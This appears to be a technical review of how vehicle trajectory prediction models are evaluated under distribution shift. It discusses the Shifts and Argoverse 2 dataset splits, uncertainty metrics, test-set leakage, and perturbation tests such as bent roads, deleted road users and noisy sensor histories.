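*Shifts* (Malinin, Gal and colleagues, 2021) presents data for testing weather forecasting, translation and vehicle motion prediction models when conditions change after training. The driving part contains 600,000 ten-second scenes that Yandex's self-driving cars recorded in six places, and 85 per cent of the scenes come from Moscow. Models receive a map and 5 seconds of history, then predict how the vehicles in view will move over the next 5 seconds.

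The standard split is as follows.

| Part | Places | Weather | Scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Moscow | No precipitation | 388,406 |
| Validation, familiar | Moscow | No precipitation | 27,036 |
| Validation, shifted | Skolkovo, Innopolis, Modiin | None, rain or snow | 9,569 |
| Test, familiar | Moscow | No precipitation | 26,865 |
| Test, shifted | Tel Aviv, Ann Arbor | None, rain, sleet or snow | 9,939 |

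The shifted validation and test sets use different cities, so a model tuned to do well in Innopolis is still tested in Ann Arbor. This guards against a weakness of ordinary location splits, in which repeated tuning on a "new" city gradually fits the model to that city.

Yandex's engineers favoured scenes where their prediction system had made mistakes and places where their fleet drove less often. As in Argoverse, the scenes are therefore harder than ordinary driving.

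Malinin and colleagues tested two kinds of neural network, behavioural cloning (BC) and the deep imitative model (DIM), each alone and as an ensemble of five. BC imitates recorded driving step by step. DIM uses a more flexible probability distribution over possible paths. An ensemble pools the forecasts of several models that differ only in their random starting point. The table gives minFDE in metres for the best of up to five paths.

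| Baseline | Validation, familiar | Validation, shifted | Test, familiar | Test, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC, single | 1.718 | 2.113 | 1.733 | 2.420 |
| BC, ensemble | 1.617 | 1.976 | 1.636 | 2.278 |
| DIM, single | 1.497 | 1.720 | 1.511 | 1.983 |
| DIM, ensemble | 1.482 | 1.698 | 1.493 | 2.000 |

Errors rose by 31 to 40 per cent from the familiar test set to the shifted one, but by only 15 to 23 per cent between the corresponding validation sets. The difference may reflect how much each group of cities differs from the training data. Most of the shifted validation scenes come from Skolkovo and Innopolis, in Russia, while the test cities are in Israel and the United States. Five cities are too few to establish that pattern, but they show that a model's raw increase in error in one set of new cities can be a poor predictor of its increase in another.

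Pooling five models generally improved accuracy here, but not robustness. It lowered BC's errors by about the same proportion everywhere, so the relative increase in error in the new cities hardly changed. The DIM ensemble was slightly better than the single DIM in every column except the new test cities, where it was slightly worse.

The shifted test set changes both the place and the weather, but the weather can explain only a limited amount because most of the scenes have no rain, sleet or snow. The test part of the full dataset has 5,726 scenes with precipitation across all six places. Moscow accounts for 3,669 of them, since 26,865 of its 30,534 test scenes have no precipitation. That leaves at most 2,057 for Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor, about a fifth of the shifted test set.

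The new cities probably account for much of the single BC model's increase in error, from 1.73 m in Moscow to an average of 2.42 m. If the model did as well in dry weather in the new cities as in Moscow, its error in the remaining fifth of the scenes would have to be about 5 m, nearly three times as high, to produce that average. This calculation is approximate because the number of vehicles varies between scenes. The model may transfer badly to the new cities, or their traffic may be harder to predict.

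Researchers can separate these causes with data that the standard split leaves unused. The training part of the full dataset includes about 62,000 Moscow scenes with precipitation, and the validation and test parts have several thousand more. Testing a model on these would change the weather but not the city. The training part also includes 24,625 scenes from Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor. A model trained on them would give an estimate of E(B→B), and therefore of the transfer gap, as long as the Moscow model in the comparison trained on a similarly small number of scenes. Malinin and colleagues supplied tools for making such splits and planned to release the full data after their competition ended in November 2021.

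### Whether uncertainty rises with error

Malinin and colleagues assume that no model will be accurate in every new situation. They therefore want a model's uncertainty to be high where its error is high, so that a car can slow down or request help from a remote operator. In their baselines, the uncertainty score for a vehicle is low if the ensemble assigns high probability to its best paths, and high otherwise.

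The error-retention curve tests this score. A researcher ranks all predictions by uncertainty, replaces the most uncertain one with the true path, recalculates the average error, and repeats this until every prediction has been replaced. The curve plots the average error against the share of predictions retained. If the uncertainty score is useful, the largest errors disappear early and the curve falls steeply.

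The example uses five invented predictions with errors of 5, 2.5, 1, 1 and 0.5 m, which average 2 m. The "perfect" row replaces them in order of true error, largest first. The "model" row uses the order from a model that wrongly ranks the 2.5 m prediction as least certain and ranks the rest correctly. Replaced predictions count as zero error, and the average always includes all five.

| Share retained | 100% | 80% | 60% | 40% | 20% | 0% | Area |
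|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect ranking | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.58 |
| Model's ranking | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.68 |
| Random ranking, on average | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 | 1.00 |

The area under the curve (R-AUC) summarises it in one number, and lower is better. A random ranking gives a straight line on average, with an area of half the initial error. The example model improves on a random ranking by 0.32 out of a possible 0.42, or about three quarters.

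R-AUC mixes accuracy with the quality of the uncertainty score. If a second model halved all five errors but ranked them at random, its area would be 0.50, lower than the first model's area with a perfect ranking. Malinin and colleagues recognized this problem and added a second curve. They set a threshold for acceptable error and measured how well the uncertainty score separated predictions that met it from those that did not.

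They also had to choose an error measure for the curve. Weighting each path's error by its probability can reward a model for predicting a midpoint between the likely outcomes. Suppose that half the drivers at a junction end up 10 m to the left and half 10 m to the right, give or take a metre. A model that predicts both endpoints with equal probability has an expected weighted error of about 10.4 m, since each path is nearly right half the time and about 20 m off otherwise. A model that predicts only a path straight ahead, which no driver takes, has a slightly lower error of about 10 m.

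Their alternative, cNLL (corrected negative log-likelihood), avoids this by giving credit when any predicted path with a reasonable probability comes close to the truth. For a single path with a probability of 1, it reduces to half the sum of the squared distances:

cNLL = ½ · Σₜ ‖x(t) − y(t)‖²

Shifts records five positions a second, so each path has 25 distances to add up. Doubling a constant error from 2 m to 4 m raises the score from 50 to 200, so large errors dominate the average. On the test set, the single BC model's cNLL rose 64 per cent, from 60.2 in Moscow to 98.8 in the new cities, while its minFDE rose 40 per cent.

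On the combined test set, both the single BC model and the BC ensemble have a much lower R-AUC than a random ranking would give. The single model has an average cNLL of 67.9, so a random ranking would give an area of about 34.0, but its actual area is 12.9. The ensemble's area is 10.6, against about 32.6 for a random ranking. DIM has lower average errors than BC, but its areas are larger, at 14.3 for the single model and 15.2 for the ensemble, because its uncertainty scores are less informative.

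But a model can lower the curve considerably without detecting anything unfamiliar. Yandex tagged 433,576 vehicles in the test part of the full dataset as stationary and 413,920 as moving forward, so nearly half the vehicles may be standing still. If their errors are close to zero, a score that only distinguishes parked cars from moving ones halves the area under the curve compared with a random ranking, because it removes all the moving cars first. With the probability-weighted average error in place of cNLL, the baselines' areas are between 48 and 57 per cent of those for random rankings. The baselines may be detecting more than whether a car is parked, but that distinction alone could produce similar figures.

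Malinin and colleagues also tested directly whether the uncertainty scores were higher in the new cities. Their measure, ROC-AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen case from the shifted data has a higher uncertainty score than one from Moscow. A score that can't distinguish the two gives 50 per cent. The four baselines reached between 50.9 and 52.8 per cent on the test set. Their errors were about a third higher in Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor, but their uncertainty scores hardly changed.

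Even a score that tracked error perfectly would not reach a ROC-AUC of 100 per cent, since some cases in Moscow are harder than some in the new cities. If the single BC model's errors followed an exponential distribution in both groups, with a mean of 1.73 m in Moscow and 2.42 m in the new cities, ranking the cases by their true errors would give a ROC-AUC of only 58 per cent. The baselines score below 58 per cent, but the gap is smaller than a comparison with 100 per cent suggests.

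Malinin and colleagues suspect that the main cause is uncertainty inherent in traffic. Nobody can be sure which way a car will turn at a junction in Moscow or Ann Arbor, and this may mask the extra uncertainty from an unfamiliar place. Their weather-forecasting results support measuring the two separately. For temperature forecasts, the ensemble's total uncertainty detected shifted data with a ROC-AUC of 66 per cent, while a measure of disagreement between its members reached 80 per cent, though total uncertainty was better at identifying large errors. The motion baselines averaged their members' scores and ignored the disagreement, which may have made them worse at recognizing new cities.

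Schumann, Mészáros and colleagues (2025) introduced *STEP*, a framework for training and testing models under consistent conditions. They found that state-of-the-art models were still vulnerable to distribution shifts and to road users who deliberately try to cause errors.

*Forecasting the Past* (2026) continues the research on detecting shifts with the same data. It derives a warning signal from gradients, which measure how a network's output or error responds to small internal changes, and compares this signal with the 2021 baseline on Shifts. Because the scenes in Shifts differ mainly in their surroundings, the paper also alters the first Argoverse dataset to create unusual driving behaviour. It scores detectors by ROC-AUC. A detector that flagged every scene in Ann Arbor and none in Moscow would get a perfect score, but a car that slowed down at every flag would often do so when its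 forecast was accurate.

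## 2021 to 2026: Argoverse 2 divides its scenarios at random

In 2021, Argo AI released its second dataset, Argoverse 2, which covers six cities instead of two. It splits its scenarios at random, whereas Yandex kept whole cities out of its training data that year. The answers to the Argoverse 2 test set have since become public, which makes newer scores harder to trust.

### How Argo AI picked the scenarios

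Wilson and colleagues began with fleet recordings that carried tags for interesting or hard-to-predict events. Their software trimmed each recording to 30 seconds and scored every track on five points:

- the type of road user, to collect enough examples of rare types such as motorcyclists
- its movement, especially sharp turns and strong braking or acceleration
- the complexity of the map, with high scores for lane changes and paths through intersections
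- the number of other road users nearby
- its relation to the recording car, with high scores for tracks that cross the car's intended route

Because of the last point, the dataset favours road users that a self-driving car would have to respond to. The software then cut the recordings into non-overlapping 11-second windows. In each window, the highest-scoring track that stayed visible throughout became the focal agent. According to Argoverse's *Overview*, the team searched thousands of hours of driving to find the 250,000 scenarios, which total 763 hours.

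To check that the score identified hard cases, Wilson and colleagues ran WIMP, their strongest baseline, on the test scenarios and fitted a curve to its miss rate. Scenarios with higher scores were harder to predict, but the team published this relation only as a plot, so its strength is difficult to quote. Overall, WIMP missed the true endpoint in 42 per cent of vehicle scenarios, even with six predicted paths.

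Most focal agents nevertheless go roughly straight. Gadzhiev and Morochko (2026), in *Learned versus Kinematic Trajectory Prediction under Reduced Observation Frequency*, sorted the 24,984 test scenarios by how far the focal agent's heading changes. The heading changes by less than 15 degrees in 74 per cent of them and by more than 45 degrees in only 13 per cent. A vehicle that brakes for a junction or pulls away from a stop also counts as going straight, so these scenarios are not necessarily easy.

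Straight-line forecasts do badly on Argoverse 2, though less badly than the original paper suggests. Wilson and colleagues reported an average error of 7.75 m for the constant-velocity method on an early version of the dataset, but Gadzhiev and Morochko got 4.40 m on the final test set by using the velocity between the last two observed positions. They suspect the older baseline used the average velocity over the whole 5-second history, as the first Argoverse's baseline did over its 2-second history.

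The choice of velocity makes a large difference when a vehicle changes speed. Suppose a car slows steadily from 10 m/s to 2 m/s during the 5 observed seconds, then stops after another metre or so. Using its average velocity of 6 m/s, the method predicts that it will be 36 m ahead after 6 seconds. Using its last velocity, the method predicts 12 m. Even the better version of the method ended more than 2 m from the true endpoint in 85 per cent of the test scenarios, so Wilson and colleagues were right that assuming constant velocity can't solve the dataset.

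### The same streets in all three parts

The released dataset has 199,908 training, 24,988 validation and 24,984 test scenarios, drawn at random from a single pool. Wilson and colleagues say they divided the scenarios this way to make the training set as large as possible while leaving enough varied scenarios to measure errors accurately.

Since many scenarios can share an intersection, a test junction is rarely new to the model, as a rough calculation shows. The pool covers about 2,220 km of road, which works out at 113 scenarios per kilometre, and the selection concentrates them at intersections. Suppose that n scenarios share a junction and one of them is in the test set. Each of the others has an 80 per cent chance of being in the training set, so the chance that none of them is there is

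0.2ⁿ⁻¹

This gives 20 per cent for two scenarios, 4 per cent for three and 0.16 per cent for five.

Some training and test scenarios may be even more closely related. A 30-second recording has room for two 11-second scenarios. If the random draw assigned them separately, a model could train on the same cars at the same junction a few seconds before or after the test case. Wilson and colleagues describe the split as random and don't mention keeping such pairs together.

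A model that had only memorised the traffic at its training junctions would fail in the separate test districts that Chang and colleagues reserved, but it could do well on Argoverse 2. Each Argoverse 2 scenario includes a map of everything within 100 m of the recording car's path, with lane boundaries to the nearest centimetre. Few junctions have exactly the same geometry, so the model could use the map to recognise a junction from its training data.

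The Waymo Open Motion Dataset is similar in scale, with about 104,000 recordings from six cities and 1,750 km of road. It also has training, validation and test parts. The test answers are secret, but that doesn't show whether the test streets also appear in the training data. Wilson and colleagues say Waymo's scenario selection and data format are similar to their own, but their comparison doesn't cover how Waymo assigned recordings to the three parts. Without that information, a low error on Waymo's test set is not evidence that a model can handle unfamiliar streets.

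### Whether a benchmark should test familiar streets

A random split is a suitable test for a robotaxi company that serves a fixed district. A model that depends on an HD map can only work on mapped streets, and the cars that map a street can record its traffic at the same time. Zhong, Ni and colleagues (2022), in *Aware of the History*, note that many car companies and navigation apps already collect the tracks of road users at particular locations. A robotaxi company can legitimately use such knowledge of local traffic, and a test that excluded it would underestimate how well the company's model will do.

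A random split also spreads rare cases evenly. The Argoverse 2 test set has 463 scenarios with a cyclist or motorcyclist as the focal agent. If the whole pool has ten times as many, the number in a random tenth of it would typically differ from 463 by only about 20. A split by city would be much less even. Keeping Miami out of training, for example, would remove many of the motorcycles. A higher error in Miami could then come from having fewer motorcycles in training rather than from the unfamiliar streets.

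The drawback is that a random split rewards knowledge that doesn't transfer when a company expands to a new city. A model that has learned where drivers turn left at several thousand junctions can score as well as one that has learned how drivers generally turn left.

A random split isn't an ideal test for a company operating in a fixed district either. The company uses past recordings to predict future traffic, but a random split mixes the dates, so a model can train on scenarios recorded after the test case. The dates matter because an intersection's lanes and crosswalks may change between visits, which is partly why Wilson and colleagues gave each scenario its own map. A split by date would test whether what a model has learned about local streets stays useful as they change.

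### How much earlier tracks from the same spot help

Zhong and colleagues directly tested how much local knowledge helps. For each vehicle, they collected recorded tracks that began near its current position, usually within 0.5 m, and gave them to the forecasting model as an extra input. They used only the observed 2 seconds of each track to avoid revealing the true futures. In testing, the tracks came from the test set itself.

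They also trained a "student" version of each model, which forecasts without the local tracks. During training, it learns to imitate the internal features of the version that receives them. It therefore has to infer local habits from the map and the current traffic.

The team added these methods to existing models on the first Argoverse and on nuScenes, a dataset of a thousand 20-second scenes. The table shows how much the final error of a single predicted path changed on the test sets.

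| Dataset | Model | With local tracks | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | P2T | −14% | −12% |
| nuScenes | LaneGCN | −45% | −7% |
| Argoverse 1 | LaneGCN | −7% | −9% |
| Argoverse 1 | DenseTNT | −4% | −2% |

The 45 per cent improvement would be strong evidence that knowing a place helps prediction, but some of it may come from a data leak. The method collects tracks by distance, regardless of time. Suppose one nuScenes test case shows a car during seconds 0 to 2 of a scene, and another shows the same car during seconds 2 to 4. The later track begins where the car is at second 2, so the model would receive the first 2 seconds of the path it must predict as an example of local traffic. This could happen whenever a scene supplies several cases for one vehicle, unless the team filtered out such tracks.

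The same leak would be smaller on Argoverse. Consecutive sequences there start 2.5 seconds apart, so the later track begins half a second after the moment of the forecast. Its starting point would be within 0.5 m of the car's position at that moment only if the car was moving at less than 1 m/s.

On Argoverse, however, the student version of LaneGCN did slightly better than the version with local tracks, so the improvement can't depend much on having tracks from the test streets. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the collections of tracks may sometimes be too small to be representative. The student's additional network components account for roughly half of its gain over the original LaneGCN. When the team trained the student without imitation, its final error was 3.72 m, compared with about 3.9 m for the original and 3.54 m for the full student.

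Breaking down the Argoverse validation set by the number of available tracks gives better evidence that local knowledge helps. Errors are in metres for a single path.

| Local tracks | Share of vehicles | Original LaneGCN | With local tracks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 24% | 3.33 | 3.36 |
| 4 to 7 | 14% | 3.25 | 3.19 |
| 8 to 11 | 10% | 3.22 | 3.13 |
| 12 to 15 | 9% | 3.00 | 2.87 |
| 16 or more | 43% | 2.66 | 2.60 |

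The extra input made the forecasts slightly worse when there were fewer than four tracks, but reduced the error by 2 to 4 per cent when there were more. The tracks also had to come from almost exactly the same spot to help. When Zhong and colleagues extended the radius from 0.5 m to 1.5 m, LaneGCN's test error rose from 3.61 m to 3.86 m, nearly as high as without any local tracks.

On Argoverse, a few seconds of data on other vehicles' movements at the same spot seem to improve forecasts by a few per cent at most. A model trained on Argoverse 2 could benefit more, because its training data includes complete 11-second scenarios from many of the test junctions. But it would have to identify each junction and apply what it learned there, whereas Zhong and colleagues' model received the relevant tracks directly, so the benefit could also be smaller.

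### Validation and test errors compared

If new streets caused large errors, comparing the gap between validation and test errors on the two Argoverse datasets might show it. *Efficient Motion Prediction* (Prutsch, Bischof and Possegger, 2024) lists both errors for several models on Argoverse 2, including its own EMP-M and EMP-D. For the first Argoverse, Zhong and colleagues' results provide both errors for LaneGCN. The validation error is the average of the five groups above, weighted by size, and the test error is calculated from the percentage improvements they report. All errors are minFDE in metres, and none come from ensembles.

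| Model | Dataset | Paths | Validation | Test | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaneGCN | Argoverse 1 | 1 | 2.99 | about 3.9 | +30% |
| QCNet | Argoverse 2 | 6 | 1.27 | 1.29 | +1.6% |
| Forecast-MAE | Argoverse 2 | 6 | 1.44 | 1.43 | −0.7% |
| Forecast-MAE, pre-trained | Argoverse 2 | 6 | 1.41 | 1.39 | −1.4% |
| EMP-M | Argoverse 2 | 6 | 1.46 | 1.43 | −2.1% |
| EMP-D | Argoverse 2 | 6 | 1.39 | 1.37 | −1.4% |

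The LaneGCN figures are for a single path, so they are not directly comparable with the others. *Trajectory Mamba* (Huang, Cheng and Wang, 2025) lists test errors on the first Argoverse for the best of six paths: 1.36 m for LaneGCN and 1.17 m for HiVT, a later model. It does not give validation errors for either model.

Other results suggest that the first Argoverse's test set is also harder than its validation set when models predict six paths. On the Argoverse 2 test set, the pre-trained Forecast-MAE has a higher error than QCNet (1.39 m against 1.29 m). But on the first Argoverse, Forecast-MAE's validation error (1.05 m) is lower than QCNet's test error (1.07 m).

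Huang and colleagues' own model, Tamba, has a test error of 1.24 m on Argoverse 2. They also report an error of 0.951 m and label it as an Argoverse 2 validation result. If the label were right, Tamba's test error would be 30 per cent higher than its validation error, a far larger gap than for any other model on that dataset. The label is probably wrong, because 0.951 m is close to other models' validation errors on the first Argoverse. If the figure belongs to the first Argoverse, the corresponding test error is 1.07 m, which is 13 per cent higher.

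The small differences between validation and test results on Argoverse 2 are about what chance would produce. Gadzhiev and Morochko's 95 per cent confidence interval for the constant-velocity method's final error extends about 1 per cent either side of the average, so two random sets of this size could easily differ by 1.5 per cent. The validation and test sets contain the same mix of streets, so comparing them can't show how a model would do on new streets.

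The 30 per cent gap on the first Argoverse doesn't measure the effect of new streets either, because its validation streets are also new to the model. In the earlier notation, if A is the training districts, B the validation districts and C the test districts, the validation score is E(A→B) and the test score is E(A→C). Measuring how much the error rises on new streets would also require E(A→A), the error on held-out traffic from the training districts, which the official split doesn't provide.

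The test districts may be harder. LaneGCN's error in the validation set ranges from 2.66 m at the busiest spots to 3.33 m at the quietest, so a different mix of spots could noticeably change the average. Speed also matters, because the same relative mistake produces a larger error in metres at higher speed. *TPCN* (2021), a paper on another forecasting model, shows the distribution of vehicle speeds for each part of the dataset.

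Developers also choose their settings on the validation set, which lowers the validation error. But they do the same on Argoverse 2, where test errors are at most 2 per cent higher than validation errors. Unless LaneGCN's settings were tuned unusually closely to the first Argoverse's validation set, a difference in difficulty more likely explains most of the gap.

### How Argoverse 2 could test new streets

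The Argoverse 2 data could be divided by city or district, but no such split seems to be in common use. Wilson and colleagues say that the dataset's software lets users work out how the scenarios' locations relate to each other. They tested WIMP across the two Argoverse datasets, but those datasets differ in prediction time, selection of scenarios and types of road user as well as in streets.

A more direct experiment would train two models of the same design on the same number of scenarios from the same city, then test both on the same streets. Only one model's training data would include other scenarios from those streets. Because the test cases would be the same for both models, the difference in error would show how much training on those streets helps.

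Each scenario's map extends 100 m from the recording car's path, so paths in the two areas would have to be at least 200 m apart to keep their maps from overlapping. Withholding a whole city would avoid the overlap, but it would combine the effect of unfamiliar streets with the effects of different driving habits and a different mix of vehicles.

If familiarity improves performance by only a few per cent, as Zhong and colleagues' results on Argoverse suggest, a single pair of models might not be enough to detect the effect.

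### Differences between training runs

Training the same model twice usually gives slightly different errors, because the network starts from random values and processes the training scenarios in a random order. Schumann and colleagues examined this effect with their testing framework, STEP. According to Gadzhiev and Morochko's summary, they found that training noise can make small differences between models insignificant.

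The leading models on Argoverse 2 often have very similar scores. In Huang and colleagues' list, Tamba has a brier-minFDE of 1.89, QCNet 1.91 and BANet 1.92, with gaps of about 1 per cent and 0.5 per cent. Gadzhiev and Morochko trained a small network ten times in each of several settings and found that the standard deviation of its average test error was between 0.4 and 2.3 per cent.

Suppose two models each vary by 1 per cent from run to run and one is truly 1 per cent better. The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 1.4 per cent. If the errors are normally distributed, the better model would score worse in about one comparison in four, or about one in eighty if each model's results were averaged over ten runs. These figures are just an illustration, because large models that use maps may vary more or less than Gadzhiev and Morochko's small network, which received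 only the focal agent's history.

Some of the improvements from local tracks are also small enough for training noise to matter. DenseTNT's error on Argoverse fell by 4 per cent with the tracks and by 2 per cent in the student version. Repeated training runs would show whether changes of that size are reliable. A larger test set wouldn't, because it makes the measurement of each trained model more precise without reducing training noise.

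### The release of the test answers

Argo AI originally kept the true futures of the test scenarios secret and scored predictions on a server. The Argoverse team has since released the test annotations because it is moving away from hosted servers, according to an undated notice that was on its website by April 2026. Gadzhiev and Morochko downloaded the annotations in October 2026 and used them to score their models.

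A team can now test hundreds of variants on the test set and publish the best result, or even train on the test set. It could also do the latter by accident if it pools public driving data to train a large model and forgets to leave out the test scenarios. SEPT, a model from 2023, reached a minFDE of 1.15 m while the answers were hidden. If a new model reaches 1.13 m on the public test set, readers need to know how its developers used the test data before they can conclude that it is better than SEPT.

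Gadzhiev and Morochko show how a team can still use the test set fairly. They trained on 50,000 scenarios from the official training set and used another 5,000, rather than the test set, to choose settings and decide when to stop training. They recorded their hypotheses and analysis plan in a code repository before processing any data. They later revised the plan three times, and one revision changed the model's inputs after a trial run had gone badly, but readers can still compare the earlier versions in the repository.

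The release also lets researchers break down the average score, for example by type of road user. Gadzhiev and Morochko's network had an average error of 3.11 m with the full history, 29 per cent lower than the constant-velocity method's. For pedestrians, however, its error was about 8 per cent higher than the constant-velocity method's. Pedestrians are the focal agents in only 6 per cent of the test scenarios, so this barely affects the average. Researchers could already make such comparisons on the public validation set, but developers often use that set to choose their models.

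The futures that models must predict are now public for all three parts of Argoverse 2. Researchers can combine the parts and divide the data again by street, district or city, which would add the test set's 24,984 scenarios to the nearly 225,000 whose futures were already public.

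## 2022 to 2026: testing models on altered scenes and degraded inputs

When a model's error is higher in Ann Arbor than in Moscow, the cause may be the streets, the drivers or the weather. Researchers can find the cause more easily by changing one thing in a recorded scene and running the model on both versions, since any difference in the forecasts then comes from that change. These tests need no new recordings and work on any dataset with public future trajectories, which now includes the Argoverse 2 test set.

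### Bent roads

On the first Argoverse dataset, good models almost never predicted that a car would leave the road. They might have been using the shape of the road or just extending the car's past movement, which usually gives the same forecast. *Vehicle trajectory prediction works, but not everywhere* (Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues, 2021) tested which it was by bending the road ahead of the car.

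Their software first rotates the scene so that the car is driving along the x-axis. It then shifts every point of the map sideways by an amount that depends on its distance ahead:

(x, y) → (x, y + f(x − 5))

The function f is zero for negative inputs, so the road keeps its shape up to 5 m ahead of the car. Beyond that, f produces a single turn, two turns in opposite directions or a series of ripples. The software moves the other vehicles in the same way. In one of the paper's examples, f(u) = 0.002u³ for 10 m, which shifts the road 2 m to the side and turns it about 31 degrees from its original direction. The road then continues straight. The tightest part of the bend has a radius of about 13 m.

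A car can take a bend only up to a certain speed, which the team calculated from the friction coefficient μ (set to 0.7), the gravitational acceleration g and the smallest radius R:

v_max = √(μgR)

For a radius of 13 m, this gives 9.4 m/s, or 34 km/h. If the recorded car was going faster, the software slows the car's history to that speed.

The software tried 60 alterations of each scene and kept the one that put the most predicted points off the road. The table shows the results for three neural networks and a rule-based method that follows the centre of the lane. Each model was scored on one path per scene.

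| Model | Scenes with a point off the road, as recorded | Scenes with a point off the road, worst bend | Share of points off the road, worst bend |
|---|---|---|---|
| DATF | 2% | 82% | 43% |
| LaneGCN | 1% | 66% | 23% |
| WIMP | 1% | 63% | 22% |
| Lane following | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The search picked the worst bend for each model, so these are not failure rates for bends in general. If a model had an independent 1 in 60 chance of failing on each bend, a search through 60 bends would still find a failure in 64 per cent of scenes.

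Scenes chosen because another model failed on them are a fairer test of LaneGCN, since they were not selected for its weaknesses, though they are still unusually hard. LaneGCN's predictions left the road in 63 per cent of the scenes on which WIMP had failed and in 44 per cent of those on which DATF had failed. The failure rate also depends heavily on how sharp the bends are. With the gentlest bends, the search made LaneGCN's predictions leave the road in only 8 per cent of scenes.

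Bahari and colleagues suspect that the models rely too much on past movement. In most of the training scenes, a car's history largely indicates where it is going, so a model can do well without making much use of the map. If the road bends only after the history ends, the history doesn't show that the car will turn. When the researchers trained LaneGCN further on a mixture of recorded and altered scenes, the share of scenes in which its predictions left the road fell from 66 to 46 per cent, and its errors on the recorded scenes stayed the same.

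The team also looked for real roads that resembled the altered ones. They sampled 20,000 random map squares, each 200 m wide, from each of four places: New York, Paris, Hong Kong and New Mexico. For a given altered scene, they retrieved the ten most similar squares and ran the model on them. The model's predicted paths left the road in examples from all four places. The paper also includes real roads that the model handled correctly, but it doesn't give a failure rate.

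Some newer models still have this problem. *Path Diffuser* (2025), which presents a model that generates traffic for simulators, tested that model and several others on roads with the same bends. The others often produced straight paths where the road curved. Path Diffuser stayed on the road more reliably because it starts from candidate paths that follow the lanes. All of these models generate traffic rather than forecast it, so the results don't show how often the current leaders on Argoverse would predict paths that leave a bent road.

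### Removing road users who should not matter

A forecast should hardly change if a parked car on the far side of a junction disappears. Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Causal Agents*, using Waymo's validation data. For each 20-second recording, five people marked the road users that influenced the recording car's driving. The team treated a road user as relevant if at least one person marked it, and on average only 13 per cent were. The team then deleted all the others and compared the models' forecasts of the recording car's path before and after.

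The average error barely rose because decreases in some cases largely offset increases in others. The deletion made the forecast more accurate in about 43 per cent of cases. If the errors in two scenes are 0.3 m and 0.5 m and the deletion swaps them, the average stays at 0.4 m, although each error has changed by 0.2 m. Roelofs and colleagues therefore also averaged the absolute change in error across scenes. The errors below are minADE in metres for the best of six paths.

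| Model | Error before | Error after | Average size of change | Change relative to error before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPath++ | 0.376 | 0.395 | 0.141 | 37.5% |
| Scene Transformer | 0.250 | 0.265 | 0.067 | 26.8% |
| Wayformer | 0.393 | 0.406 | 0.101 | 25.7% |

The paper's headline figure, 25 to 38 per cent, comes from the last column and measures how much the error changed, whether up or down. MultiPath++'s average error rose by only 5 per cent. In most scenes the error changed by less than 10 cm, but in a few it changed by more than a metre, and occasionally by as much as 8 m.

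Across all the models tested, deleting the irrelevant road users changed the error by 0.131 m on average, almost as much as deleting the relevant ones (0.145 m). This was partly because there were many more irrelevant ones. When the team deleted only as many irrelevant road users as there were relevant ones, the average change was 0.051 m.

Some forecasts broke the rules of the road after the deletion, although the map was unchanged. The models may have been using parked cars and other traffic to work out where the road was. They may also have had little practice with nearly empty scenes. Training MultiPath++ with some of the stationary road users randomly removed reduced the average change from 0.226 m to 0.183 m. It also lowered the model's ordinary error from 0.900 m to 0.819 m. (This version of the model predicts all road users, which is why its error is higher than in the table.)

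Some changes in a forecast are reasonable, though. In a queue of five cars, the labellers were supposed to mark only the car directly in front of the recording car. But if the first car in the queue brakes, the recording car will soon have to brake too, so a good model should use that information. Deleting the first car removes that information, and the test counts the resulting change in the forecast as a weakness.

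In *Super Agents and Confounders*, Jost, Paparusso and colleagues (2026) repeated the deletion with MTR and EDA, two models from 2022 and 2023. The average change was 12.7 per cent of the original error for MTR and 17.0 per cent for EDA. These changes are smaller than those found in 2022, but the comparison is loose because the models differ and Jost and colleagues trained theirs on only a fifth of the Waymo data.

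They also measured how much each neighbour helped or harmed the forecasts of QEANet, a model for the nuScenes dataset. Across five copies of QEANet trained from different random starting points, the neighbours that helped matched only slightly more often than chance. The model's minADE over ten predicted paths was 1.05 m with all neighbours, 1.12 m with none and 0.96 m with only the helpful ones.

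The last figure probably overstates the harm from the other neighbours. The team used the true future to identify the helpful neighbours, and this selection lowers the error even if some of the neighbours' effects are random. For MTR on Waymo data, leaving out the unhelpful neighbours barely changed the error (0.695 m against 0.700 m), while removing all neighbours raised it to 0.893 m.

Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *ControlledShifts*, made the deletion test harder. They set aside the 15 per cent of scenes with the largest number of irrelevant road users, trained four models on the rest, and then tested the models on those scenes with the irrelevant road users removed. The models' minADE was 23 to 35 per cent higher than on ordinary validation scenes, and minFDE 21 to 27 per cent higher.

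Part of this increase does not come from the deletion. The team also tested a simple network that receives neither a map nor any neighbours, so deleting road users can't affect it. Its minADE still rose by 6 per cent and its minFDE by 12 per cent, which suggests the crowded scenes are harder to predict. Testing the four models on the same scenes without the deletion would have separated the two effects.

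### Noisy and attacked histories

Salehi, Lusvarghi and colleagues (2026) tested how much models depend on the clean tracks in benchmarks. In *Robust Trajectory Prediction Under Sensing and V2X Noise*, they added realistic errors to the histories in Argoverse 2 and tested five published models, including DeMo and DeMo++, which ranked sixth and eighth on the leaderboard.

The study simulated two sources of error. The first is the car's own sensors, whose error has a standard deviation that rises from 5 cm at 50 m to 14 cm at 140 m. The second is the V2X (vehicle-to-everything) radio messages that the car relies on for road users that are hidden or too far away. These messages carry over any error in the sending vehicle's estimate of its own position, and the study varied the standard deviation of that error up to 2 m. The table gives the results for DeMo++ with six predicted paths.

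| Errors added to the histories | minFDE | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.12 m | 12% |
| Sensor errors only | 1.39 m | 16% |
| Sensor errors and 0.5 m radio errors | 1.88 m | 23% |
| Sensor errors and 1 m radio errors | 2.52 m | 28% |
| Sensor errors and 2 m radio errors | 3.40 m | 33% |

Salehi and colleagues describe the models as relatively robust to sensor errors, but sensor errors of a few centimetres raised DeMo++'s minFDE by 24 per cent, more than the difference between many models on the leaderboard. Radio errors raised prediction errors much more, in some cases to six times their value on clean data at the highest level. Of the five models, DeMo++ was the least sensitive and Forecast-MAE the most.

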